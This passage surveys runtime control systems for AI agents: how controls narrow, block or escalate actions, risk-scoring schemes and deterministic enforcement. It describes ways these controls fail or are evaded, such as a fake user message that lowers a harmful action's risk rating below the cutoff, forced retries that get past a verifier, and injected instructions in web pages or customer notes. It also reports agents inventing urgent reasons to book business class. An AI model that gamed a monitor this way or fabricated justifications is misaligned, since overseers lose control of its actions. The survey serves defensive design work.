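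Before each action, the control system must also check whether that action would push the total over the limit. *Persistent Billable State* includes a circuit breaker that stops further calls once spending passes a threshold, but it does not cap the call that crosses it. That may be tolerable when the bill is a few cents, but with customer data, one email could disclose all 4,000 rows before the breaker stopped the next one. If the session limit is 300 rows and the agent has already sent 250, the system should respond to a request for 100 more by either emailing 50 or refusing.

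The unit that the limit counts also matters. Suppose the agent sends the contractor data on the same 300 customers in four emails, each with a different three columns. A count of distinct customers stays at 300, even though the contractor receives all 12 columns, while a count of cells rises with each email. The counter should also follow the recipient across sessions, or the agent could reset the limit by starting a new one.

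Several agents working at once can exceed a shared limit if their records are out of date. With a limit of 300 rows, two agents might both see that 250 have gone out and each send another 50. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges that a system whose shared records update with a short delay may miss violations when many agents run at the same time. One fix is to have each agent reserve rows from a central counter before sending them. The same counter should cover delegated work. Tripathi and colleagues narrow the budget when one agent calls another, but a limit on each agent is not enough if three agents can each send 300 rows.

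A total limit can also leave a task unfinished. If the limit were 250 rows, 50 customers with late deliveries would get no call. *Agentic Security* suggests reserving 5 to 10 percent of a session's budget for reporting. Tripathi and colleagues go further by restricting an agent to actions that save a draft or another usable result once it has spent a substantial part of its budget without producing anything. For the support agent, the simplest approach is to set the limit at the 300 customers the task requires.

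### Requests with several parts

A user may ask for several things at once, only some of which the policy allows. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the contractor the phone list and give her a login for the customer database. The control system can refuse the login and let the list go out. This resembles narrowing, but it drops a whole action instead of shrinking one.

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built a system that applies this rule to customer service. Before the system runs, a language model turns the company's written policy into a flowchart of required steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting confirmation. Each time the customer writes, a second model, the verifier, lists the open requests, finds the first unfinished step for each and tells the agent what to do next. Its instructions include refusing only the blocked request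 and completing the others, instead of transferring the whole conversation to a human.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. Each score below is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Domain | Tasks | Agent alone | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 0.460 | 0.620 |
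| Retail | 114 | 0.596 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 114 | 0.193 | 0.614 |

The average across the three domains rose from 0.42 to 0.62, although the retail gain was not statistically significant. The telecom gain was the largest, probably because that policy relies most on steps in a fixed order. Kang and colleagues did not test the rule about blocked requests separately, so its contribution is unknown. The customers were also simulated, and conversations took more than five times as long with PolicyGuide as without it.

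PolicyGuide still sometimes stopped too early. On a 40-task telecom test, it failed to reach the right outcome in 18 of 160 attempts. In ten of those, the verifier transferred the customer to a human even though the policy allowed a repair. In another 52 attempts, the outcome was right, but the agent had not followed all the required steps in the right order.

PolicyGuide is a weaker safeguard than a control system that must approve every action. It intercepts the first unauthorized change after each customer message, then lets the agent retry without another check until the customer writes again. In a stress test, all 130 forced retries got through. The verifier also fails open if it crashes.

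Carrying out only the allowed part of a request is sound only if that part complies with the policy on its own, does not depend on the blocked part and leaves the user better off than doing nothing. The phone list meets these conditions. By contrast, if a customer asks an airline to cancel her flight and book a later one, but the agent can't make the new booking, cancelling the old flight would leave her with no way to travel.

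The benchmark's policies contain similar traps. In telecom, the agent may restore a suspended line only after the customer has paid all overdue bills, so it cannot refuse the payment and still restore the line. In retail, the agent can change the items in an order only once. If a customer wants to exchange a shirt and a lamp but the new lamp is out of stock, exchanging only the shirt would prevent her from choosing another lamp later.

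Agents can also make the opposite mistake. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists both errors among its failure types. Some agents commit before the user has confirmed more than one of several items, while others reject two requests as incompatible when they could have carried out both together. The retail policy addresses the first error by requiring the agent to confirm that the customer has listed every item before it makes the single permitted change.

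## Which risk classes permit narrowing?

Few companies can quantify the expected harm of every action, so many designs sort actions into risk classes and fix the verdict for each class in advance. The simplest scheme would allow the lowest class, narrow the next, escalate the one above that and deny the highest. Published designs don't follow this scheme closely. Some have a verdict for altered actions but no risk class that leads to it, and others have no such verdict.

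### AARM's four categories

Errico's AARM specification requires a control system to support five verdicts: ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, DEFER and STEP_UP (escalation). It also defines four categories of action. The control system first checks the company's written policy, then compares the action with the session so far, including the user's original request and the data the agent has already read.

| Category | Written policy | What the session shows | Verdict |
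|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always prohibits the action | Ignored | DENY |
| Context-dependent deny | Allows the action | The action doesn't fit the user's request | DENY |
| Context-dependent allow | Denies the action by default | The action clearly fits the request | ALLOW or STEP_UP |
| Context-dependent defer | Either | Too little information, or conflicting signs | DEFER |

A policy might deny deletions by default, but the control system could allow one if the user had asked the agent to clean up her own test data. A forbidden action, such as deleting the company's main database, stays blocked regardless of any request or explanation.

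None of the four categories leads to MODIFY. Errico instead makes it an option for individual policy rules. Each rule has a condition, a verdict and a priority, and a rule whose verdict is MODIFY can also have a function that rewrites the action. A company can therefore attach MODIFY to any action, and nothing requires the rewritten action to be smaller. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), a web edition published under the name of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes MODIFY only as executing "a transformed version" of the action. The closest thing to a rule about narrowing is that a deferred action may resume once "safe constraints are applied", but Errico doesn't specify the constraints.

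The wording of the company's rules also matters, because narrowing can change the verdict only if the rule depends on something that narrowing removes, such as dates of birth in the attachment. One of Errico's sample rules denies emails to recipients outside the company if the agent has read personal data earlier in the session. The support agent read 4,000 customer records before proposing its email, so this rule would block the three-column version and even an email with no attachment. Errico also gives sending unencrypted personal data to outside systems as an example of a forbidden action. The three-column list still contains names and phone numbers, so sending it would be forbidden too, although the agent could propose an encrypted version.

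### AEGIS's risk bands

AEGIS, a proposed architecture for governing agents, comes closer to the simple scheme. *AEGIS Governance Engine Specification* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a control system that first checks that the agent holds the necessary capability and that the company's policy allows the action. An explicit denial overrides every other rule, whereas AARM would defer an action if two rules of equal priority returned MODIFY and DENY. The control system also denies any action that matches no rule. It computes a risk score from 0 to 100 only after these checks, and the score selects one of four verdicts: ALLOW, CONSTRAIN, ESCALATE or DENY.

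CONSTRAIN approves the action with mandatory restrictions, which must be machine-readable and enforceable. A filter limiting the attachment to 300 rows would qualify, but an instruction to be careful would not. The specification contains no test of whether a restriction reduces what the action can do.

A companion page from the same project, AEGIS (2026), explains how to calculate the risk score. It carries the same date in March as the engine specification, but its scale runs from 0 to 10 and its cutoffs are different:

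| Band | Engine specification | Companion page, multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0–30: allow | 0–20: allow |
| Second | 31–60: constrain | Above 20, up to 50: allow with extra monitoring |
| Third | 61–80: escalate | Above 50, up to 80: escalate |
| Highest | 81–100: deny | Above 80: deny |

The companion page and the engine specification agree only on the cutoff for denial. In the companion page's example, an agent that queries security records at 3 a.m. scores 2.87, which calls for extra monitoring. The equivalent score in the engine specification, about 29, falls in the lowest band, where the action goes ahead without restrictions. An action that scored 5.5 under the companion page would go to a human reviewer, but the engine specification would let it run with constraints at the equivalent score of 55.

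The second bands also do different things. Extra monitoring doesn't limit the action's reach, so the contractor would still receive all 48,000 cells, though the company would have a detailed log of the leak. The companion page also attaches any standing constraints that belong to a capability, but it does so in both bands where it allows actions, so the score doesn't affect them.

The score itself is a weighted average of five factors, each rated from 0 to 10:

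0.30 × recent failures + 0.25 × distrust of the agent + 0.20 × danger of the capability + 0.15 × unusual behaviour + 0.10 × warnings from other organizations

Averaging lets low ratings on some factors offset a high rating on another. The most dangerous capability adds only 2.0 points, so a fully trusted agent with a clean record could use it without triggering extra monitoring if the policy allowed it. An action needs more than 5 points to reach a human reviewer, and no single factor can add more than 3. One of the page's own test cases requires a score between 5 and 8 when an analyst queries a production system at 3 a.m. and other organizations have issued two warnings. The formula gives at most 3.1 if the analyst has the same trust score as in the page's other test.

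Narrowing an action would also do little to lower this score, because only the factor for unusual behaviour depends on the size of a request. The agent's failures, its trust rating and outside warnings don't depend on the size of the attachment, and the danger rating depends on the email tool and its setting. Cutting the spreadsheet from 48,000 cells to 900 could lower the score by 1.5 points at most, and might leave the email in the same band.

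### Checks that cannot offset one another

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) rejects this kind of averaging and proposes that an action must pass every mandatory check, so a failed or unfinished check blocks it. Such rules are called non-compensatory, because a good result on one check can't make up for a bad result on another.

Suppose the support agent's control system adds 0.45 to a risk score if the recipient is outside the company, 0.30 if the email contains dates of birth and 0.25 if it contains more than 1,000 rows. It blocks any email that scores 0.60 or more. An email that sends 4,000 dates of birth to a colleague in another department scores 0.55 and goes through. Zabolotnii uses the same weights and threshold, taken from an example in a vendor's documentation, for a different set of warnings.

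Zabolotnii proves that a score like this makes the same decisions as separate vetoes only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which is 0.25 here. At that threshold, any one warning blocks the email. At any higher threshold, an email whose only warning is for too many rows gets through, although a veto would stop it. The proof assumes that every warning is a yes or no, that both methods use the same warnings and that each warning can occur on its own.

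Zabolotnii also tested the two methods on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes a change to a file. Of the 63 changes that should have been blocked, the score with the vendor's settings let through 56 and the separate checks let through none. After Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the checks on every case. Both methods did much worse on new cases written by OpenAI's Codex, which had not seen the checks. They let through the same 35 of 79 harmful changes. Seventeen of those were outside what the checks were meant to catch and two were errors in the test setup, which leaves 16 failures out of 62. A better rule for combining warnings would not have prevented these failures, because none of the checks detected the danger.

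Zabolotnii's proposal has no verdict that narrows an action. After a failed check, the system can retry, switch to another component, escalate, defer or stop. But separate checks suit narrowing better than a single score does, because the record of a refusal identifies the check that failed. If the spreadsheet email fails because it contains dates of birth, the control system can remove that column and run all the checks again, whereas a score of 45 wouldn't show what to remove.

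### Matching the verdict to the problem

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) bases the verdict on what is wrong with the action and whether its effects can be reversed. If a required document is missing, the control system asks for it. If the approver isn't senior enough, the system escalates. It pauses the action when it can't determine which version of the policy applies, or when the facts have changed since an earlier approval, and it denies anything the policy prohibits. When an action has several problems, the strictest verdict applies.

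Reversibility changes the control system's verdict only when it is unclear whether the recorded facts support the agent's assessment. In that case, the system may let a reversible action go ahead under monitoring, but it escalates an irreversible one. A missing document or an explicit prohibition gets the same response whether or not the action is reversible.

None of the verdicts narrows an action, which makes sense for the problems that Bhadane and colleagues list. In one of their examples, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a payment of $4,800, but a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. If the agent proposed paying $7,200, a control system could satisfy the subset test by cutting the payment to $4,999, but the claim would then skip the senior review that the rule requires. A smaller payment also can't supply a missing document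 or settle which policy applies. Narrowing helps when an action would be acceptable with a smaller scope, and their list doesn't include that kind of problem.

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases of their own. It caught all 15 approvals that later events had made invalid, whereas a comparison system built never to recheck approvals caught none. The number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. The test shows that the software follows its rules in these cases, but it doesn't compare this way of choosing verdicts with any other.

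*Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a specification from the vendor ChainIT, separates the risk class from the verdict. Its system assigns each transaction to one of three risk tiers, based on factors such as its value, reversibility and the payee's history. The tier determines how thoroughly the system must verify the transaction, and the company's rules then determine which of eight verdicts the transaction receives. A high-risk payment can therefore go ahead after passing stricter checks, but a payment that breaks a rule can't, even if it is low-risk.

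One of the eight verdicts, "Allow with Controls", can apply in any tier and permits a transaction subject to restrictions such as limits, monitoring or reporting. For example, if a finance director takes up a public office that calls for closer scrutiny, her company might lower the amount that agents acting for her can spend without approval. A payment that needs such controls can go ahead only after the system has applied them, evaluated the payment again and reached a plain Allow.

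Blackburn and colleagues also tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact transaction. Cutting a payment from $5,000 to $3,000 would change the fingerprint, so the approvers would have to approve the payment again. Zabolotnii's design likewise cancels an approval if the action changes before it runs. A control system that follows either design should therefore narrow an action before asking a reviewer to approve it, so the reviewer sees the version that will run.

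### Risk estimates that can only tighten a verdict

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps risk estimates but limits their effect on the verdict. Its control system first checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorizes this kind of action on this target. For sensitive actions, it also rates the risk as low, ambiguous or high. A high rating can make the verdict stricter, but even a low rating can't authorize an action that neither the task nor a trusted policy covers. Suppose a web page tells the support agent to copy the customer list to an "audit" address. The copy remains unauthorized even if the system mistakenly rates it as low risk.

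AEGIS's companion page describes a similar safeguard, in which the system scores only actions that the policy has already allowed. AARM is more permissive because a close match with the user's request can turn a default denial into an approval. This avoids blocking legitimate work, but a mistaken judgment about the user's intent can let a harmful action through.

AIRGuard has seven verdicts: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine and block. Sandboxing, which runs an action in an isolated environment, is the closest to narrowing. For example, if the agent runs a script on a copy of the user's files, the originals stay safe. This transforms the action rather than narrowing it, because the original action would not have created a copy.

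Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two sets of simulated tasks. On AgentTrap, which includes attacks hidden in agent add-ons and their helper files, AIRGuard cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3 to 5.5 percent. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only slightly, from 88 to 84 percent. That share fell more on DTAP-150, which covers fields such as finance and law. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it dropped from 94 to 76 percent, while the success rate of attacks fell from 18 to 6 percent. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show whether seven verdicts work better than a choice between allowing and blocking.

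### Different cutoffs for different permissions

Risk classes can also guide narrowing before the agent proposes any action. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that gives an agent only the permissions its current task seems to need. The system sorts 15 permissions into three tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. A classifier reads the task description and gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1. Under the recommended settings, the system requires a score of 0.8 to grant a Tier 1 permission, 0.6 for Tier 2 and 0.4 for Tier 3. The support agent would therefore receive a Tier 2 permission that scored 0.7, but not a Tier 1 permission with the same score, such as reading the customer database.

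Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system to block actions in a real company. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lose a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks really needed, averaged across the types of permission. Noyan tried six sets of cutoffs with each of two classifiers, a small model called RoBERTa-large that Noyan had trained for the job and the general-purpose Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the 12 combinations met the standard on the 100 test tasks. These four show the trade-off:

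| Classifier | Cutoffs for Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 27% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 14% | 0.865 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 10% | 0.697 |

Only the two RoBERTa-large settings were precise enough, and both left more than a fifth of tasks without something they needed. Noyan got slightly better results by replacing the classifier's judgment about emailing outsiders with a fixed list of approved cases. Under the recommended settings, this lowered the failure rate from 21 to 18 percent and raised precision to 0.940.

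Noyan also estimates how much dangerous access the system removes, counting a Tier 1 permission three times as heavily as a Tier 3 one. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of this weighted total, and adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4 percent. However, the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent.

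### Narrowing in the middle classes

Only the AEGIS engine specification ties narrowing to a middle range of risk:

| Design | Status | What determines the verdict | Where narrowing fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errico: AARM | Specification | Policy and session context | Any rule can use MODIFY, but no category leads to it |
| Tannenbaum: AEGIS engine | Specification | Policy, then a score from 0 to 100 | Scores from 31 to 60 |
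| AEGIS: risk-scoring page | Specification | Policy, then a score from 0 to 10 | No score band leads to it |
| Zabolotnii: mandatory checks | Prototype | Every check must pass | No such verdict |
| Bhadane and colleagues: runtime control | Prototype | Type of problem and, in one case, reversibility | No such verdict |
| Blackburn and colleagues: Provable Compliance | Specification | Company rules, with checks set by risk tier | "Allow with Controls", in any tier |
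| Qin and colleagues: AIRGuard | Evaluated system | Authority, then estimated risk | Sandboxing is the nearest equivalent |
| Noyan: permission scoping | Evaluated prototype | Confidence score and the permission's tier | Every tier, before the task starts |

The case for narrowing actions in the middle risk classes rests on expected harm. Narrowing a low-risk action, such as sending one order number to a colleague, removes useful information and prevents almost no harm. For the most dangerous actions, even a rare mistake in the narrowed version would do too much harm. In the middle classes, the full action is too risky, but the company could tolerate an occasional mistake in the narrowed version. This reasoning supports having a middle band but gives little guidance on where it should begin and end, and the engine specification provides no evidence for its cutoffs of 31 and 60.

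A moderate score isn't enough reason to narrow an action, either. The spreadsheet email might score in the middle band because it includes too many columns, and removing some would fix that. But it might also score there because the control system can't confirm who the recipient is, and then the system should defer the email. A company should therefore permit narrowing in a middle class only when the risk comes from the action's reach.

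Classification mistakes make a middle band riskier than it looks. Rating a harmless email too high loses the company some useful work or a reviewer's time, but rating a dangerous action too low lets part of it go ahead. An attacker may therefore only need to lower an action's rating to the middle band, rather than make the action look harmless. Zabolotnii cites a test of a system that held a tool call for a person's decision if a language model rated its risk 3 or higher out of 10. The testers added a fake user message, which lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 and put 12 of 30 attempts below the cutoff. On the AEGIS engine's scale, the same drop would take the average from 81, in the range for denial, to 37, in the range where the action runs with constraints.

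Missing the risk was also AIRGuard's most common failure when Qin and colleagues examined the attacks that still succeeded on AgentTrap. With two GPT models as the agents, 17 attacks succeeded, and in 11 of them AIRGuard hadn't identified the decisive action as dangerous. Adding a narrowing verdict would not have helped in those 11 cases, because it would apply only to actions identified as risky.

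Fixed prohibitions offer some protection because AARM's forbidden actions and AEGIS's explicit denials apply whatever the risk estimate. The control system should also reclassify the narrowed action before letting it run. Blackburn and colleagues require this for payments, but the AEGIS engine attaches its constraints after scoring and doesn't calculate a new score. For the support agent, a second check could show that the three-column email still needs a reviewer because the contractor's address is unfamiliar. It would not catch door codes in the name field if the control system treats every name as harmless, because the system would make the same mistake both times.

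## Why do some systems require narrowing to be deterministic?

Once a company's rules permit narrowing, something has to work out the smaller action. For the spreadsheet email, a few lines of code could delete nine named columns, or a language model could remove whatever the contractor doesn't seem to need. The code is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever the recorded inputs and the policy version are the same. The model might remove different columns from the same spreadsheet on different days. Several designs for controlling agents require deterministic decisions, partly because of a gap in the older theory of software that corrects other software.

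### Stopping a program and editing it

That theory is called runtime enforcement. A monitor watches a program's actions one at a time and steps in before an action that would break a policy. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed the simplest kind of monitor, which must either accept each action or end the run. Khoury and Hallé (2018) explain in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that such a monitor can enforce only "safety" policies, where a violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can repair it. "Never send a date of birth outside the company" is a safety policy.

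Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors with two more powers, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action, so that the run continues without it, and it can insert an action that the program never requested. Suppose the support agent queries the customer database, emails the full spreadsheet to the contractor and then adds a note to the support ticket. Three monitors enforcing the rule about dates of birth would let different things happen:

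| What the monitor can do | Actions that take effect |
|---|---|
| Stop the run | Query |
| Suppress actions | Query, ticket note |
| Suppress and insert actions | Query, three-column email, ticket note |

Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, describe every such response as a transformation of one action:

- a ▸ a leaves the action alone.
- a ▸ τ suppresses it, where τ stands for a step that nobody outside can see.
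- a ▸ b replaces it with another action.
- • ▸ b inserts an action when the program has done nothing.

In this notation, narrowing is a ▸ b with the extra condition that b's effects are a subset of a's.

Editing also lets a monitor enforce policies that it can't enforce just by stopping the run. For example, a rule might require every withdrawal to be followed by a matching deposit. A monitor that can only stop the run has to decide whether to allow the withdrawal before it knows whether the deposit will come. An edit automaton can hold the withdrawal back, wait for the deposit and then release both.

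This only works if the program can carry on as though the withheld action had happened. Khoury and Hallé repeat an example from Ligatti's group that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then watch how the program handles the reply, because there will be no reply. They therefore sort actions by whether the monitor can block them, insert them, do both or only observe them, and they put sending an email among those it can block but not insert. Narrowing requires the power to block the original action and to carry out the replacement. A control system with no access to the mail server could stop the spreadsheet but could not send the shorter version, unless it rewrote the arguments and let the agent's own email tool send it.

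### Many correct answers

Researchers usually judge a monitor by whether it is sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets through satisfies the policy. It is transparent if it leaves a run that already satisfies the policy unchanged, or replaces it with an equivalent one. All three monitors in the table are both sound and transparent. They are transparent because each would have let the three-column email through if the agent had proposed it.

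Soundness and transparency don't determine what a monitor should do with a bad action. Soundness requires only that the result obey the policy, and transparency covers only runs that were already acceptable. A monitor that replaced every forbidden spreadsheet with a birthday greeting to the contractor would satisfy both. The subset test rules out the greeting, because the original email could not have delivered one, but it still accepts both the two-column email and the 100-row email.

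Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, reports a related complaint from Nataliia Bielova and colleagues that most methods do not separate the policy from the monitor, so the person writing the policy also has to work out how to enforce it. For narrowing, this means somebody must choose among the acceptable replacements in advance or leave the choice to the component that rewrites the action.

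The choice can vary even when no language model is involved. Suppose one rule deletes phone numbers from outgoing attachments and another replaces them with dialling codes. Both apply to the spreadsheet. If the software runs whichever rule happens to load first, the same proposal can produce two different emails. Cassar deals with ambiguity by translating each policy into an equivalent standard form before generating the monitor, and proves that the resulting monitors are deterministic, sound and transparent. The proof covers monitors that suppress actions. Generating replacements is harder because the policy would also have to specify the replacement.

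### What a fixed rule makes possible

If a reviewer approves the three-column email, the contractor should receive that exact email. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) ties each approval to one exact action, as Blackburn and colleagues do for payments. If the policy changes, Wu and colleagues' system must also deny the action or decide again. In their prototype for money transfers, each approval works only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same approval simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded.

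If a rewriter ran again after the review and cut the spreadsheet differently, the approval would no longer be valid. A deterministic rewriter prevents this, but so does saving the result. A model could write the narrowed email once, and the control system could store it and show that copy to the reviewer. The need for exact approvals is therefore a weak argument against using a model.

A stronger reason is that deterministic decisions can be replayed. After a leak, a company may want to know whether a stricter policy would have prevented it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control system built around this idea. Its verdict depends only on the action, the policy and the recorded state of the system, so the company can rerun an old action under a new policy without running the agent again. If a model wrote an email last month, the saved copy shows what the model did then, but rerunning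 the model under the new policy gives only one of the emails it might have written.

Replay also requires the control system to record everything that the rule used. Wu and colleagues make the time of the decision an explicit input, so that an approval that had not expired at that time still counts as valid when an auditor checks the case a year later. Fatmi advises against network lookups while computing a verdict. The list of late deliveries changes through the day, so a rule that queried the shipping system might keep 300 customers at noon and 280 an hour later. The control system therefore has to save the list it used.

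A fixed rule is also easier to test. If the code removes the right columns from a test spreadsheet once, it will do so every time until somebody changes it. A language model that passes the same test once might fail it the next time, so the company would have to repeat the test many times to estimate how often it fails. In both cases the company learns little about untested spreadsheets, although a short piece of code has few enough branches that a tester can try them all. Tannenbaum's specification for the AEGIS engine requires replay tests before each release, with a target of zero mismatches between original and replayed decisions, but doesn't report whether any implementation has met that target.

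The last reason is that an attacker could manipulate a model that does the narrowing. Customer records contain text that customers typed, and one of them could write in a delivery note that auditors need the complete record. A model deciding what to cut might follow that instruction. Code that deletes the "date of birth" column does not interpret the cells, so the note cannot affect it. This protection comes from treating the text as data. Determinism alone would not provide it, because a model that always chose its most likely next word could be repeatable and still follow the same note every time.

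### When the effects have no reliable limit

A fixed rule is only useful if the control system can also tell what the resulting action will do. Zhu and Wang, whose extra layer of checks can restrict an agent's existing permissions but never add to them, make this a condition for running a call. Their system must not execute a call immediately if any of the following holds:

- The call's estimated risk is above a set threshold.
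- The system's confidence in its reading of the user's request is below a set minimum.
- The call is not "boundable", meaning that the system cannot establish a reliable limit on its effects.

The effects of deleting one named record can be bounded if the tool can't touch anything else. The effects of running a script that the agent has just written usually can't be, unless the surrounding software restricts which files and services the script can reach.

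If a call fails this test but fits the user's request, the system can save it as a draft, ask for confirmation or send it to a "preflight" check instead of denying it. The preflight check works out the call's impact, and its result is valid only for those exact arguments, so an agent that obtains a result for deleting record 123 can't use it to delete record 124.

AEGIS does something similar in a different way. Tannenbaum's engine has nine fixed steps, one of which attaches the enforceable constraints that a CONSTRAIN verdict requires. If any step fails internally, the engine must escalate or deny the action.

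Together, the two designs suggest that a system should run the smaller action only if fixed rules can compute it and enforce its limits, and should otherwise block the original action. This general rule is an inference from the designs' requirements. It is stricter about how the smaller action is produced than about what happens next, since both designs let a person review an action that the software cannot handle.

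### Clamping an argument

The simplest fixed rule is a clamp, which replaces a value above a limit with the limit itself:

rows to send = min(rows requested, 300)

A request for 4,000 rows becomes 300, while a request for 120 stays at 120, so the rule leaves acceptable requests alone.

A clamp limits how many rows go out but doesn't determine which ones. Many databases return rows in no guaranteed order unless the query specifies one, so the "first 300" could be different customers each time. Sorting by surname would make the result repeatable, but the contractor would get the 300 customers whose surnames come first alphabetically, most of whom are not waiting for a delivery. The rule needs a filter for late deliveries as well as a limit.

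Clamping each argument separately can also break a policy that links them. If an email may contain at most 900 cells, it can have 300 rows with three columns, but only 75 rows with 12 columns. Separate limits of 300 rows and 12 columns would allow 3,600 cells. Some arguments, such as the class of an airline ticket, have no numerical limit to clamp to. These cases require a method that considers all the conditions together.

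### MENTOR's solver

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) narrows actions with a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. In the paper's running example, a company's travel manual allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. An agent tries to book a business-class flight, though nothing in the task says the trip is urgent. MENTOR blocks the booking, and the solver finds that an economy ticket would be allowed. MENTOR then sends the agent the relevant rule and a suggested call with the class changed to economy.

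The agent, not MENTOR, has to propose the corrected booking, and MENTOR checks the new proposal like any other. The economy ticket costs less but reserves a different seat, so under the subset test it is a transformation of the business-class booking, not a subset of it.

The system also tracks the order of actions. One rule in the example forbids booking a route until the agent has checked its distance, and another forbids flights of less than 500 km. MENTOR turns such rules into a map of possible situations and marks every call that could leave the agent unable to finish without breaking a rule. It can therefore block a call that looks harmless by itself but would make a later violation unavoidable.

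Anand and colleagues ran each test task five times and counted it as a success only if all five attempts succeeded. These are the percentages for two commercial models on four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
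| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Every score rose, but each has a standard error of 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's gain on the retail tasks could easily be due to chance. The largest gains came on another benchmark, where Llama 3.1, a small open model, went from 0 to 76 percent on banking tasks and from 0 to 85 percent on healthcare tasks. The scores cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the solver's corrections contributed, but they suggest that advice helps. Anand and colleagues found that other guards often did worse because the agent kept repeating a blocked call.

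Llama sometimes had trouble following written advice. For such models, MENTOR can also set the probability of forbidden tool names to zero while the model is writing a tool call. Because this restricts each argument separately, a forbidden combination can still get through, so the same checker also reviews the final call.

MENTOR still relies on language models in two places. Before deployment, Claude Opus 5 translates the company's manual into formal rules. One instance writes the rules, another writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements. Agreement between the instances is some evidence that the rules are right, but not proof, and rules written by weaker models led to lower scores.

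During a task, another model, the labeler, converts text into fixed fields, such as "urgent: no". Anand and colleagues noticed that agents often invented an urgent reason in order to book business class. MENTOR takes the urgency field from the user's original request, so an invented reason has no effect. But if the labeler misreads the request and records the trip as urgent, the solver will accept business class when no economy seat is available. The labeler also reads replies from tools, which might contain hostile text. The labeler can only choose from a short list of labels, which limits the damage, but a wrong label could still allow a forbidden call.

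### Repeating a mistake reliably

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when a language model writes rules that software then applies literally. One written policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before taking any action. An employee would understand that looking up the customer is part of authentication. But the model's rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools authentication needed, so no conversation could get past that point. Another rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status.

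A deterministic gate repeats this kind of mistake with every customer, so NOMOS tests each rule before using it. For example, it checks whether the rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule's own condition, or refers to an argument that the tool doesn't have. After these checks, NOMOS repaired or rejected 37 percent of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent of the 53 for a retailer. Even when a more capable model wrote the rules, six of 91 referred to arguments that didn't exist.

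Some mistakes in rules only become visible when the rules are used. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules against recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without a gate. One rule from an early version would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls it applied to in conversations where the agent had completed its task correctly. Because the gate is deterministic, the replay shows exactly what it would have done. Determinism therefore makes errors easier to catch before release, although it also makes them recur.

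On τ²-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks, the tested rules cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. The experiment shows the value of testing rules before enforcing them, but it doesn't show how well fixed rules narrow an action, because the gate can only allow or block. A narrowing rule could go wrong in the same way. If the company deletes the "delivery notes" column because it sometimes contains door codes, it will also delete every request not to phone before noon, and each replay will reproduce that deletion exactly.

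### A limit on any set of rules

When an agent's action is a computer program, there is a mathematical limit to how far the rules can be improved. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run, where each approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. If such a gatekeeper approves every program that avoids a forbidden action, it must also approve some programs that take that action.

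The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M invisibly and performs the forbidden action only if M finishes. The second program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A gatekeeper that could approve every safe program could therefore identify every program that runs forever, which Turing's result rules out. Violations are easier to confirm, because the gatekeeper can run the program and wait for the forbidden action to occur.

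Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that tests even numbers above 2 in turn, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved in nearly 300 years.

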